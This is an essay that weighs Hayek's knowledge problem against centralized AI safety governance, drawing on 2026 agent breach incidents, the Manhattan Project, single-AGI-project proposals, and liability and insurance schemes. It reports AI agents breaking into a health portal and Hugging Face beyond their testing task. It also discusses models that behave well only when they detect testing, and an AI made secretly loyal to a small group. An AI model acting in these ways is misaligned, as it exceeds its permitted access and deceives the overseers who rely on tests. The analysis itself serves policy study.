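These cases support premise 2. OpenAI and Hugging Face each had half of the explanation for the July attack, and they completed it by talking to each other. The cases give premise 3 much less support. When OpenAI finally wrote to Services Australia, it needed only a few sentences to describe what the model had been able to reach. Tacit knowledge caused none of the delays in the table. A legal deadline for reporting would have shortened the 29-day delay, and an earlier search of the records would have shortened the 54-day delay.

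In 2026, local knowledge reached the people who needed it only when someone decided to share it, and Google decided that its incident didn't call for an announcement. In Hayek's account, prices spread the knowledge without anyone making that decision. When a tin mine fails, the price of tin rises whether or not the owner wants anyone to know about the failure.

A decentralist can point to what happened after OpenAI's announcement of 21 July. Anthropic read it and searched its own records. The following Monday it told Irregular, which had run the tests, and before the end of the month Irregular had warned all the affected developers, including Google. The dates suggest that Anthropic's message prompted the warning. OpenAI also began a wider review of its agents' past activity, partly because of the Hugging Face case, and in August that review found the Medicare breach. One announcement led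 several organizations to make their own discoveries without anyone directing them. This is evidence for premise 4, that separate actors can coordinate without a centre. But OpenAI made its announcement after Hugging Face, the victim, had already gone public, and it might have had less reason to do so if Hugging Face had kept quiet.

A central body that received every developer's incident reports might have noticed sooner that one tester's mistake had led to several of the incidents. But it would not have noticed much sooner, because at least one developer had nothing to report until late July.

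The 27 June decision to let the test continue is the closest these cases come to a failure of tacit judgment. The on-call staff, Hayek's people on the spot, had the facts but misjudged how serious the situation was. An official in a distant agency who read the same alert would probably have done no better, so the episode is a poor argument for moving the decision to a centre. But it does weaken the presumption that those closest to a problem will recognize it. OpenAI's remedy includes "centralizing and strengthening" its incident response, which suggests that its managers blame how scattered knowledge was inside the company.

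The sample is also biased toward knowledge that gets recorded. All three incidents came to light because someone had records to go back to, and an engineer's feel for a training run leaves no record. So the cases show that much important safety knowledge can be reported, but not that little of it is tacit.

### Asking a handful of companies

Hayek's planner had to learn from millions of shippers, foremen and estate agents. The AI breaches that became public in the summer of 2026 involved models from four companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. If a few developers hold most of the knowledge that AI safety depends on, a central body could ask them for it.

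This objection is strong. An agency could require the developers to hand over test results and incident records, place its own inspectors in their offices and hire some of their engineers. Hiring would even give it some access to tacit judgment. A planner who needed to know about every half-empty steamer had none of these options.

Knowledge within a company is divided among its staff. If an agency had telephoned the executives in charge of incident response at OpenAI on 6 July and asked whether anything in their research systems was worrying, the executives would presumably have described the flaw they had just reported to the software maker. They could not have explained the significance of the agents' activity, because they had not understood it themselves. The agency would have had to reach the team that noticed something odd in May, which would have required knowing that the team existed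 and had seen something. Some of the knowledge also lies outside the developers, with testers, businesses such as HBF, and victims.

Developers also have reasons not to answer fully. Cockshott and Cottrell, two defenders of planning, accepted in 1993 that a planner needs incentives as well as computers, "so that it will be in people's interest to supply accurate information" (quoted by the economists Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela in a passage reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Problem with Technosocialism*). Such incentives matter especially for a company that has to find its own failures before it can report them. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach in its own review, and a prime minister publicly rebuked it for how it handled the result. If the law punishes a company for what it finds but does not require it to look, the company's safest course is not to check its records. Reporting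 and audit laws would have to deal with this problem.

A centre with legal powers could probably gather most of what it needed to know about incidents and test results. It could then warn other developers and check whether they were following a rule. This information would help it much less in choosing which safety research to pursue, because companies cannot report the results of experiments that nobody has run.

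The remaining obstacle is the amount of material to read. To find the Medicare breach, OpenAI's security team had to look back over "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Neither officials nor OpenAI's own employees could read that many without software. Whether a centre could gather this knowledge therefore depends partly on how much of the reading AI can do.

### Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model

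Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI can remove much of the advantage of the person on the spot. They use the property-rights theory of the firm, in which ownership matters because the owner of an asset can take it away if negotiations break down.

One of their examples is a chain of cafés with a headquarters and, in the simplest version, two local managers. Either headquarters or the managers will own the shops and ovens. Each person then decides how much effort to put into something that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Afterwards they negotiate how to divide the earnings. A manager who owns her shop could carry on alone if the talks failed, so she can hold out for a larger share than a manager who owns nothing, and this gives her more reason to make the effort.

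The result depends on two numbers. Local autonomy, α, is what a manager's extra effort yields when she works alone, as a fraction of what it yields in partnership with headquarters. It lies between 0 and 1. The coordination multiplier, λ, is the factor by which the partnership yield grows when headquarters directs both shops together. It is at least 1.

The parties divide the earnings by the Shapley value, which gives each of them its average contribution over all the orders in which they could join the business. A manager joins last in one third of these orders, and her contribution there is the same whoever owns the shops. In one sixth she joins when only headquarters is present. In the remaining half she comes before headquarters and has to manage alone. The part of her incentive that depends on ownership is therefore λ/6 if headquarters owns the shops, and 1/6 + α/2 if she owns hers.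 Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when

λ > 1 + 3α.

Central ownership is then certainly better, because headquarters also has more reason to invest when it is the owner. If a manager could get a fifth of the value on her own, coordination would have to multiply the yield of her effort by more than 1.6. Below that threshold central ownership may still be better, but that doesn't follow from the formula.

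Hayek's position corresponds to the case in which managers cannot pass on their local knowledge, and a shop is worthless to anyone without the knowledge to run it. Headquarters and one manager cannot get any use out of the other manager's shop, however many ovens headquarters owns. Central ownership then brings no gain from coordination but still takes away the managers' fallback, so local ownership is better.

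AI can reverse this through two channels. It can codify what the manager knows, by learning from transcripts, sensor data and sales records. Headquarters can then own the knowledge together with the shop, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again. AI can also increase the amount of information that headquarters can process. If there are N similar shops and headquarters can follow only K of them at a time, central ownership is certain to be better when

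λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With a hundred shops and the same α of one fifth, coordination has to multiply the yield of effort by about 12 if headquarters can follow ten of the shops. If it can follow all hundred, a factor of just over 1.2 is enough.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of such a shift in retailing. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at headquarters to tell each store when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each one would stock. A centre can take over decisions like these, but a cookie company makes the same decision thousands of times and knows by the evening whether it was right. Safety staff at a frontier developer work with models that did not exist a year ago and look for failures that may happen once in a million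 runs. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that machines do worst on rare cases, where safety-critical errors matter most, though they expect this limit to shrink as AI improves. They also accept that local decisions may have the advantage in times of turbulence and innovation.

They do not apply the model to AI safety, but it roughly fits if developers are the managers and a safety agency is headquarters. Coordination is valuable where developers share a weakness, as they did when several used the same tester. Developers also have high autonomy because they can train and test an AI system without an agency's help, and high autonomy favours leaving control with them. AI that reads logs would raise K. On these assumptions, the case for a centre is strongest for searching records and spotting faults that several developers share, and weak for judging a kind of behaviour nobody has seen before.

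In the model, managers also have less reason to learn anything new when headquarters owns both their shops and their knowledge, unless the gains from coordination are large. A developer that had to give an agency every finding and got nothing in return might likewise put less effort into finding things. The model's surplus includes only what the managers and headquarters earn, so harm to outsiders would have to be analysed separately.

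### Acemoglu's two challenges

Acemoglu had raised the same issue two years earlier, and he considers an AI planner the less serious of two challenges to Hayek. Even if an AI could collect all the data and do all the calculations that a market does, which he considers "a very big if", whoever controlled it would have enormous power. His example is the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. In his account, Stalin knew enough about the harvest and used that knowledge to extract as much grain as he could.

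The famine shows that a well-informed centre can still do terrible things. Someone could answer premise 3 by showing that an agency could get the knowledge, but they would still need to show that the agency would use it well.

Acemoglu's deeper challenge is to Hayek's assumption that markets keep information and decisions spread out. Large companies now build AI by gathering information in one place, and a great many people may end up getting their information from the same model. Acemoglu still wants decentralization, but he concludes that regulation may be needed to protect it, which reverses the usual Hayekian lesson. In 2023 he worried about a duopoly of Google and Microsoft. The field now has more leading developers than that, but concentration can also arise unnoticed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all used the same security tester without a planner telling them to, and a mistake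 at that one firm in Tel Aviv became a problem for several of them at once.

### Was the problem ever computation?

Boettke and Candela (2023), in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, reject the hope that AI will make a planned economy work, arguing that better computers have no bearing at all on the matter. Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, expressed that hope when he predicted that big data would let people "find the invisible hand of the market" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Will AI make a planned economy feasible?*, 2023). Lange had already proposed, in an essay published in 1967, putting the equations of the economy on an electronic computer and getting the answer in less than a second.

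Boettke and Candela reply with the discovery claim that people find out what a machine or a site is worth only by buying and selling it, so a faster computer has nothing to work on until they have traded. Lynne Kiesling develops the point in Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*. She distinguishes knowledge from data, which people leave behind after interpreting a situation and acting on it.

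Dapprich and Greenwood disagree in *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate*. They argue that advances in technology do matter for whether planning can work, and that the Austrians' picture of the market process does not support the conclusions they draw from it. The Austrian reply is also as hard to test as the discovery claim it rests on, since no achievement by a computer could count against it.

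Cosmos Institute answers Brynjolfsson and Hitzig more directly on tacit knowledge. Its essay describes a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. A model could learn from recordings of such meetings, but someone would first have to decide what to record, and that choice already draws on the skill the model is supposed to acquire. The institute concedes that machines now drive, although driving once looked like a skill no machine could copy. It insists that reading people is different in kind, which may be true, but people made the same claim about driving.

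The worry about what gets recorded does apply to AI safety, because a monitoring tool raises alerts about what its designers thought of, and an agency that relied on developers' logs would miss the same things the developers missed. Cosmos Institute also retells a story by the economist Israel Kirzner. A mother pays five dollars for a toy that calms her crying child, then realizes that it is only marbles in a plastic container, which she could have assembled from things in her kitchen. She had all the information but had not thought to use it. OpenAI's staff were in much the same position in June, and giving an agency more data would not by itself have made anyone more alert.

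Boettke and Candela's main argument is much weaker against a safety agency than against a central planner. The value of a machine tool may emerge only when people trade it, but whether an agent broke into a health portal on 19 June does not depend on trade, and a computer searching the records could have found out. However, no record shows whether a safeguard that nobody has built would have stopped the agent, so an agency with complete access would know no more about that than the developers do.

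## Where central direction works: firms, wartime projects and a single AI project

An organization with its own engineers can order some of them to build and test an untried safeguard. Companies, armies and laboratories direct people this way every day, often successfully. Anyone who uses Hayek to argue against central direction has to explain why his reasoning does not also count against these organizations.

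### Why firms give orders

The British economist Ronald Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why companies exist at all. Economists of his day described a market economy as one that "works itself", a phrase he took from the British official Sir Arthur Salter. Inside a company, managers rather than prices direct the work. The Economist's *Coase's theory of the firm* (2017) gives the example of an employee who changes divisions because a manager orders it, not because the new division pays more. In his 1991 Nobel lecture, Coase recalled being puzzled as a student that Western economists thought Lenin could not run Russia as one big factory when the West already had some very large factories.

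Coase argued that firms exist because using the market has costs. A buyer has to find out the relevant prices and negotiate a contract, and for many services she can't say in advance exactly what she will want. An AI company, for example, doesn't know in April which odd behaviour in a model will need study in June. It could bargain with an outside tester each time something came up, or it could pay a researcher a salary and tell her in June what to look at. It will hire the researcher if directing her costs less than repeated bargaining.

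The same reasoning explains why a firm's size is limited. Coase expected a firm to grow until organizing one more transaction inside it cost as much as leaving that transaction to the market or to another firm. Managers of larger firms make more mistakes about where people and materials would be most useful. He expected the losses from these mistakes to increase when the transactions were dissimilar or prices were likely to change. A company that makes only cookies can therefore plan on a large scale more easily than one that makes cookies, turbines and insurance policies.

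Dourado's *The Nature of the Firm*, a summary of Coase's article, describes founding a company as a bet that its owner can direct resources more cheaply than the market could. The owner eventually finds out whether she was right. A cannery that makes its own cans can compare the cost with what other firms charge for them, as Mises's company accountants would, and a rival with lower costs can take its customers. A firm also has one overriding aim, profit, so its managers can rank two projects without first settling whose purposes matter more. Hayek's argument allows this kind of planning because outside prices and rivals limit how long managers can repeat a mistake.

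### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a harder case for a Hayekian. It sold nothing, had no real competitor inside the United States and had to do things nobody had done before. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), however, Hayek made war and other temporary disasters the only exception to his rule against subordinating a free society to one purpose.

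The US Army ran the Manhattan Project from 1942 under General Leslie Groves. The project cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. Its one goal was a working bomb, and the test explosion in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 left no doubt that it had succeeded.

Groves could also claim scarce materials ahead of almost everyone else. When copper was too scarce for the magnets of a uranium plant, the project borrowed about 14,000 tons of silver from the Treasury. In peacetime the price of silver would have ruled this out, much as the price of platinum rules out platinum rails. Groves's superiors had already decided that the bomb came first, so he did not have to compare it with other uses of the metal. They could give this priority to a few projects but not to a whole economy, since the materials have to be taken from other uses.

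The project also made discoveries without a market, which complicates Hayek's claim about discovery. In 1942 nobody knew how best to make the explosive material, so the project's leaders backed several methods of separating uranium as well as reactors for making plutonium. At the Los Alamos laboratory, most of the early work on the bomb went into a gun that would fire one piece of material into another. A small group worked on implosion, which uses ordinary explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium. In the summer of 1944, measurements showed that plutonium from the reactors would go off too early in a gun. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, reorganized it around implosion within weeks. Separate companies would probably have taken longer to move so many specialists.

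A director can therefore imitate competition by funding several approaches at once, but someone has to judge each approach worth funding. Groves's project at first passed over thermal diffusion, a method of enriching uranium that the physicist Philip Abelson was developing for the Navy. In 1944, with the main uranium plants behind schedule, Oppenheimer learned of Abelson's progress and recommended the method to Groves, who ordered a plant. Abelson had been able to continue his work because the Navy was funding him and Groves did not control its research.

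A single director did not ensure that knowledge about safety reached the people who needed it. The physicist Richard Feynman described one failure in his 1975 talk *Los Alamos from Below*. Officers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, knew roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needed and did not expect to have that much in one place. They did not know that a much smaller amount could start a chain reaction in water. Emilio Segrè, a physicist visiting from Los Alamos, saw workers moving tanks of uranium solution and realized the danger. Los Alamos then sent Feynman to explain the physics to the plant's staff, who redesigned their procedures. Groves had authority over both sites, but his secrecy rules had kept the plant's staff from learning the physics and the physicists from learning how the plant handled uranium.

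### Narrow goals and wide ones

Some parts of AI safety resemble the bomb project more than others. Securing one set of model weights resembles it fairly closely. Everyone on a security team agrees that a stolen copy means failure, and the team's director can restrict access, ban personal laptops and pay outsiders to attempt a theft. Local knowledge still matters, because an engineer may know that her colleagues copy files to get around a slow system. But they all work for the same employer, who can ask about the problem and order a fix. Success is harder to observe than an explosion, because a real theft may go unnoticed, but staged attacks are a reasonable substitute. Hayek's argument therefore gives little reason to decentralize this job.

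Making the transition to advanced AI go well is a very different job. People want new medicines, secure work, privacy, protection from engineered pathogens and a say in how they are governed, and they disagree about how much of one to give up for another. A director would have to impose a common ranking of these goals, of the kind Hayek objected to. The tasks are also very dissimilar, which by Coase's reasoning makes them harder to direct centrally, and much of the knowledge belongs to hospitals, insurers, schools and soldiers who do not work for the director. No one could run a test to show that the transition had gone well.

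Many of the hardest technical problems fall somewhere in between. One example is getting a very capable model to do reliably what its developers intend. This is a single aim that few people would object to, so competing ends are hardly a problem. But a model may behave well during tests because it detects that it is being tested, and important failures may be very rare. A director who funded five techniques at once, as Groves did, might not be able to tell afterwards which had worked. Separate developers have no better test, and customers may reward a product that only looks safe. But if one developer wrongly gives up on a technique, the others can continue with it.

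Central direction is therefore safer when a job has one aim and people can see whether they have achieved it. The size of the job matters less, since central direction worked for the Manhattan Project, which was enormous.

### One project for the West

In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). He thought that no start-up could protect its model weights from Chinese intelligence, and that AI far more capable than people would need a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons. He also thought that a comfortable lead over China would let the project slow down at the dangerous moment to work on safety, while a lead of a few months would force it to rush.

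Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined the idea in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note from Forethought, an organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. They do not think a merger is inevitable. Rising training costs favour fewer projects, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects could split the revenue and both make money. A government can also get deeply involved through defence contracts without creating a single project. Aschenbrenner's project might itself consist of contracts with several companies, so part of the disagreement is over what counts as one project.

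Hadshar and Davidson accept that a merger would reduce the pressure on Western developers to neglect safety, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still race, and regulation could restrain separate companies. Rivals also have reasons to scrutinize each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. The effect on the race with China is uncertain. Pooling Western computing power might lengthen the American lead and so make it easier to pause. But China might merge its own developers in response, and American leaders who had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it politically harder to pause.

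A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. It would also attract more serious attacks, perhaps earlier, and a very large project might have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller ones combined. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger is more likely to stop weaker thieves from stealing the weights than to stop China, which has great resources and would have even more reason to try. Security is Aschenbrenner's strongest argument for central direction because its aim is narrow, but better security does not require a merger. The government could set strict security standards for several companies, or provide the security itself, and let each company choose its own research.

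Hadshar and Davidson worry most about concentration of power. A single project would have no Western rival with the expertise to expose its misconduct. Its staff might find it easier to make an AI system secretly loyal to a small group while it appeared to serve everyone, which would raise the risk of a coup. The project would also have less reason to sell its best systems, which would leave everyone else weaker by comparison. Its founders could build in checks and balances, such as limits on lobbying and a right for many companies to adapt and sell its models. But a powerful project could abandon these checks by changing its policy, whereas a company can't ignore its competitors without losing business.

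Forethought's note says much less about lost diversity of approach. It lists reduced innovation among the factors that might slow an American project, and slower progress could be an advantage if it left more time for safety work. A Hayekian would worry more about losing safety techniques that the director considers unpromising, as Groves's project once considered thermal diffusion. The director could fund minority approaches, but nobody outside the project would have a comparably powerful model for testing the ones the director rejected.

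Someone who favours a merger can reply that each extra project is another chance for somebody to build a system that nobody can control. If each project had an independent 5% chance of doing so, having five projects instead of one would raise the risk to about 23%. The chances are probably not independent, since developers use similar methods, and one may discover a danger in time to warn the rest. But diversity has a serious drawback if a single failure could be irreversible.

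Hadshar and Davidson are very unsure whether a merger would be good or bad, but guess that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. They put the risk of doom from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many people's estimates. Someone with a higher estimate might accept more concentrated power in exchange for a small reduction in that risk. They also think that how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects.

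Two of their suggestions fall between the extremes. A central project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then share models slightly behind its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Or several projects could continue, but each would need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable system. Both confine the centre to a few well-defined jobs. The second demands less of the centre, which would have to judge proposals but not come up with them.

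### Sharing the project among governments

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if AI progress became extremely fast, the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government. Countries outside the project would then have a strong reason to want a share in it. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines whether governments should build AGI together, and Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty in plain English.

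In an interview with Forethought about the series, Hadshar discusses an "Intelsat model", which would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure, not as a weapon or a science project. Intelsat began in 1964 as an international consortium for communications satellites. Members' votes depended on how much they had invested, and the United States at first held more than half of the shares. A similar arrangement might give the US government enough control that it would be willing to take part, while giving its allies some influence.

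Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis went further in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), proposing that one international institution be the only body permitted to develop advanced AI, with a moratorium on such work everywhere else. This would end the race if every major power obeyed. It would also forbid anyone outside the consortium from building a different system that might show its researchers had chosen the wrong approach.

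Sharing control among governments reduces the risk that one country's leaders will use the project against everybody else. But the bomb project could plan well partly because its leaders agreed on what they wanted, and governments with different aims would have to bargain over what the AGI is for. An international project therefore addresses the worry about power better than it addresses Hayek's worry about competing ends. Its members would agree more easily on a narrow job, such as protecting the weights, than on how to use the finished system.

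### What the Super Intelligence Force may direct

The US government now has a central body for AI, but it is far from a Manhattan Project. On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* describes the force's task as coordinating the federal government's approach to AI, and quotes Senator Mark Warner's complaint that nobody yet knew what authority Clayton's new role would have.

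The task force has a broad charter to work out how government and industry should respond to threats from AI, according to N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a Croatian report that draws on Politico. It has 120 days, though Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, can extend its work or move its functions to another agency. At their first official meeting on 15 October, its members agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, Gold reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). According to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, they also plan a system for developers to warn the government of breaches and hacks, but did not discuss new laws or rules. Clayton has said that the Federal Trade Commission or the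 Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews, leader tells CNBC*.

Scott Kupor, one of Clayton's deputies, argues for restraint in terms a little like Hayek's. According to Curi's *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026), he thinks the worst mistake would be to "assume a static set of knowledge" and build a regulatory scheme on it. This is a good objection to detailed rules that nobody can revise, but a weak one to a duty to report breaches, because that duty doesn't depend on predicting how the technology will develop. Kupor has also suggested that the government might divide AI regulation among several agencies.

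On 3 December officials met the six companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump in September. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The White House has not announced that Clayton can order a safety test, stop a training run or decide which research gets money. For now his force mostly coordinates agencies, collects information and asks companies to keep their promises.

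Under its charter, the force is reportedly to consider whether the law should require developers to report breaches (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). It has until about mid-February 2027 to answer, unless Wiles extends the deadline.

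## Hazards that have no price

A law requiring developers to report breaches would spread information about accidents that have already happened. Premise 4, that separate actors can coordinate well enough without a central body, also requires developers to guard against accidents that have never happened. In Hayek's example, canneries learn from the price of tin that it is scarce, save money by switching to glass, and eventually go out of business if they keep wasting tin. Prices are a poor way to signal the risk of a rare catastrophe caused by AI, reward developers who guard against it, or drive out those who don't.

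### Why tin has a price and catastrophe does not

Tin has a price because anyone who wants it must buy it from an owner. A developer whose model might kill millions of people imposes that risk on them without paying them, so the developer's costs stay the same even if the model becomes ten times more dangerous.

Shareholders in an AI developer can lose only what they invested, so its share price leaves out most of the harm to everyone else. Anthropic raised $81 billion on 19 November 2026, in the largest initial public offering on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. It had warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing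 also leaves out the harm to people who aren't shareholders.

The risk of extinction would affect Anthropic's share price even less. In September one Anthropic employee put the odds of extinction at more than 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* An investor who agrees gains nothing by selling Anthropic shares and buying another company's, because extinction would make both worthless.

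Prices also fail to reward safety, because customers can't tell from ordinary use whether a model will do something terrible once in a million runs. They do react quickly to what they can see. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which was slow by its standards, and thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, connects this with customers' disappointment in its recent models. A good reputation for safety helps only partly, because developers share the blame for one another's failures. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

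Finally, a developer can profit from taking a risk before any loss occurs. A wasteful cannery sees its mistake in the year's accounts, but a developer that runs a 0.1% chance of disaster each year has a 99% chance of getting through a decade without one. Meanwhile it collects the revenue, and a rival that spent more on safeguards may have gone out of business. If the disaster does come, it may also ruin developers that were careful.

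Developers sometimes hold back anyway. Later in November Anthropic delayed training its newest model by at least six weeks. No price prompted the delay, though, and a competitor that does not wait gains that time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices developers make. He also asked for mandatory testing.

### Making developers pay

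Courts can put a price on harm after it happens. Tort law lets people sue those who injure them, so a developer that expects to pay damages has a reason to take care even if its customers notice nothing. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has developed this idea furthest for AI. His *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier developers to people who blast with dynamite or keep a tiger, whom courts already hold strictly liable.

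Liability works well when a court can identify the victims and the defendant can afford to pay them. S&P Global reports that in September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who had accused it of pirating half a million books to train its chatbot. The settlement comes to about $3,000 a book, so other developers can now estimate what a pirated library might cost them.

No defendant can afford a catastrophe. Lawyers call someone judgment-proof who can't pay the damages they may cause and so has too little reason to avoid causing them. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion runs a 0.1% chance each year of causing $50 trillion of harm. The expected harm, and the most the developer can expect to pay, are

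0.001 × $50 trillion = $50 billion a year

0.001 × $500 billion = $0.5 billion a year.

The developer therefore bears at most 1% of the cost it imposes. A safeguard that halved the danger would be worth $25 billion a year to the world but only $250 million to the developer. If the safeguard cost $1 billion, a developer that cared only about profit would not adopt it.

Even 1% is probably too high. Much of a developer's value is profit that investors expect later, and those expectations would collapse after a disaster. CBS News expected Anthropic's value to top $1 trillion, but thezvi puts its money on hand at $131 billion.

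### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil thinks that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He would therefore make developers pay for the risk of these disasters in advance, when their systems cause smaller accidents that they can afford to pay for. If an AI system caused modest harm in a way that could have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages to the compensation for the victim's loss, to reflect the disaster the developer had risked.

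Weil's rule might apply to the July attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face said it had contained the breach, so ordinary damages might be small. Under the rule, a jury would also consider how likely agents with the same tendencies were to do something far worse, and OpenAI would pay for having taken that risk.

For the $500 billion developer, these damages would have to average about $50 billion a year. If a near miss happened once every ten years, each would have to cost $500 billion, which is everything the developer has. If one happened every hundred years, each would have to cost $5 trillion, and the developer would be judgment-proof again. So the proposal can close the whole gap only if near misses are at least a hundred times as common as the catastrophe. If they are rarer, the proposal still helps, but developers remain undercharged.

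*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) raises four objections to the proposal. Courts have never used punitive damages this way, and doing so may violate the constitutional right to due process. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, so a victim who lost $10 million could usually be awarded less than $100 million in punitive damages. Courts may also struggle to find smaller harms that are actually correlated with the larger risk. Judges and juries would have to estimate the risk case by case. A developer ordered to pay such damages might not know what to change.

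A developer could also prevent the near misses without reducing the danger. It might train its agents to avoid the small break-ins that lead to lawsuits without changing whatever would make them dangerous on a larger scale. Weil accepts this objection in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. He answers that damages should depend heavily on how closely the small harm and the large risk are correlated, so that a developer pays most where preventing one would also prevent the other. The principle is right, but applying it requires detailed knowledge of why a model misbehaved, so Weil's formula loses much of what makes strict liability attractive to a Hayekian.

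Dean Ball has broader doubts about tort law. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* he recalls that by the 1980s American liability law had become so unpredictable that makers of vaccines and aeroplanes, day-care providers and even towns could not afford insurance or could not get it at all. He also notes that most cases end in settlement or dismissal and very few reach trial, so courts rarely establish what happened or set a precedent. This is also a problem for Dickinson, who relies on the law to grow case by case.

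### What an insurance premium can report

Insurance could turn a developer's uncertain future liability into a price it pays now. Weil's current proposal includes compulsory liability insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities, according to a Harvard College (2026) announcement of a talk by him.

Suppose an insurer covers thousands of small firms whose AI agents make payments. It finds that firms where a person approves every large transfer make half as many claims as the others, so it charges them about half as much. A manager can learn what the approvals are worth by comparing the two premiums, without reading any accident reports, much as a cannery learns from the price of tin how scarce tin is.

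An insurer may also have reason to pay for safety work that no single customer would fund. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects the neighbours. The owner gets nothing for protecting them, but an insurer that covers most of the street saves money on every house. Similarly, an insurer that covered several AI developers might fund research into a fault they all shared.

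All of this depends on records of losses. If ten developers each run a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe for ten years, there is a 90% chance that no catastrophe happens. If the true risk were ten times smaller, the chance would be 99%. After a decade without a catastrophe, an insurer could hardly tell which risk was the true one, so it could not work out whether to charge $50 billion or $5 billion.

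Records of ordinary AI losses are also thin. IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026) describes a report by Allianz Commercial, a large insurer. AI incidents in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's database rose from 179 in 2023 to 453 in 2025, but insurers often file the resulting claims under cyberattacks, product liability or crime, so it is hard to tell how many claims involved AI. Claims alone would not place AI among the twenty largest causes of loss for commercial insurers, although it came second in Allianz's 2026 ranking of business risks.

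Insurers can run tests instead. They often set the premium for an AI system after simulating how often it makes mistakes, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. They also ask for evaluation results and model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models, according to Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026). These insurers are guessing from much the same evidence as a regulator would, but they lose money if they guess badly.

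Insurance can also discourage honesty. Help Net Security warns that insurers may treat a company's answers about its safeguards as guarantees and refuse to pay if those answers prove wrong. David Sacks, a member of the White House AI task force, has suggested that an insurer could sometimes deny executives cover because of a safety problem that staff had reported internally. He meant this to give the voluntary safety accord some force, but it could also make executives prefer that staff not put such problems in writing.

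### What insurers sold and refused in 2025 and 2026

Many insurers have preferred not to cover AI risks at all. In late 2025, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from corporate policies, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Aicentral's *The coverage gap* reports that WR Berkley wanted to exclude "any actual or alleged use" of AI, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions.

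In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions across 49 states by the middle of the year. A company can infer from an exclusion that its insurer is worried, but it gets no figure to compare with the cost of a safeguard.

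According to the broker Aon, more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers do cover is "silent", meaning that ordinary policies neither mention nor exclude it. Premiums that don't reflect AI risk give policyholders no reason to use AI carefully.

Some insurers do explicitly cover AI. Munich Re insures against errors by AI models, up to $50 million. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that, from January 2027, Cowbell plans to offer small and medium-sized American businesses a policy that covers agents that exceed their authority. The largest developers would like billions of dollars of cover, but George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the *Wall Street Journal* that cover of that size "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Munich Re's $50 million limit is one millionth of the $50 trillion in the example.

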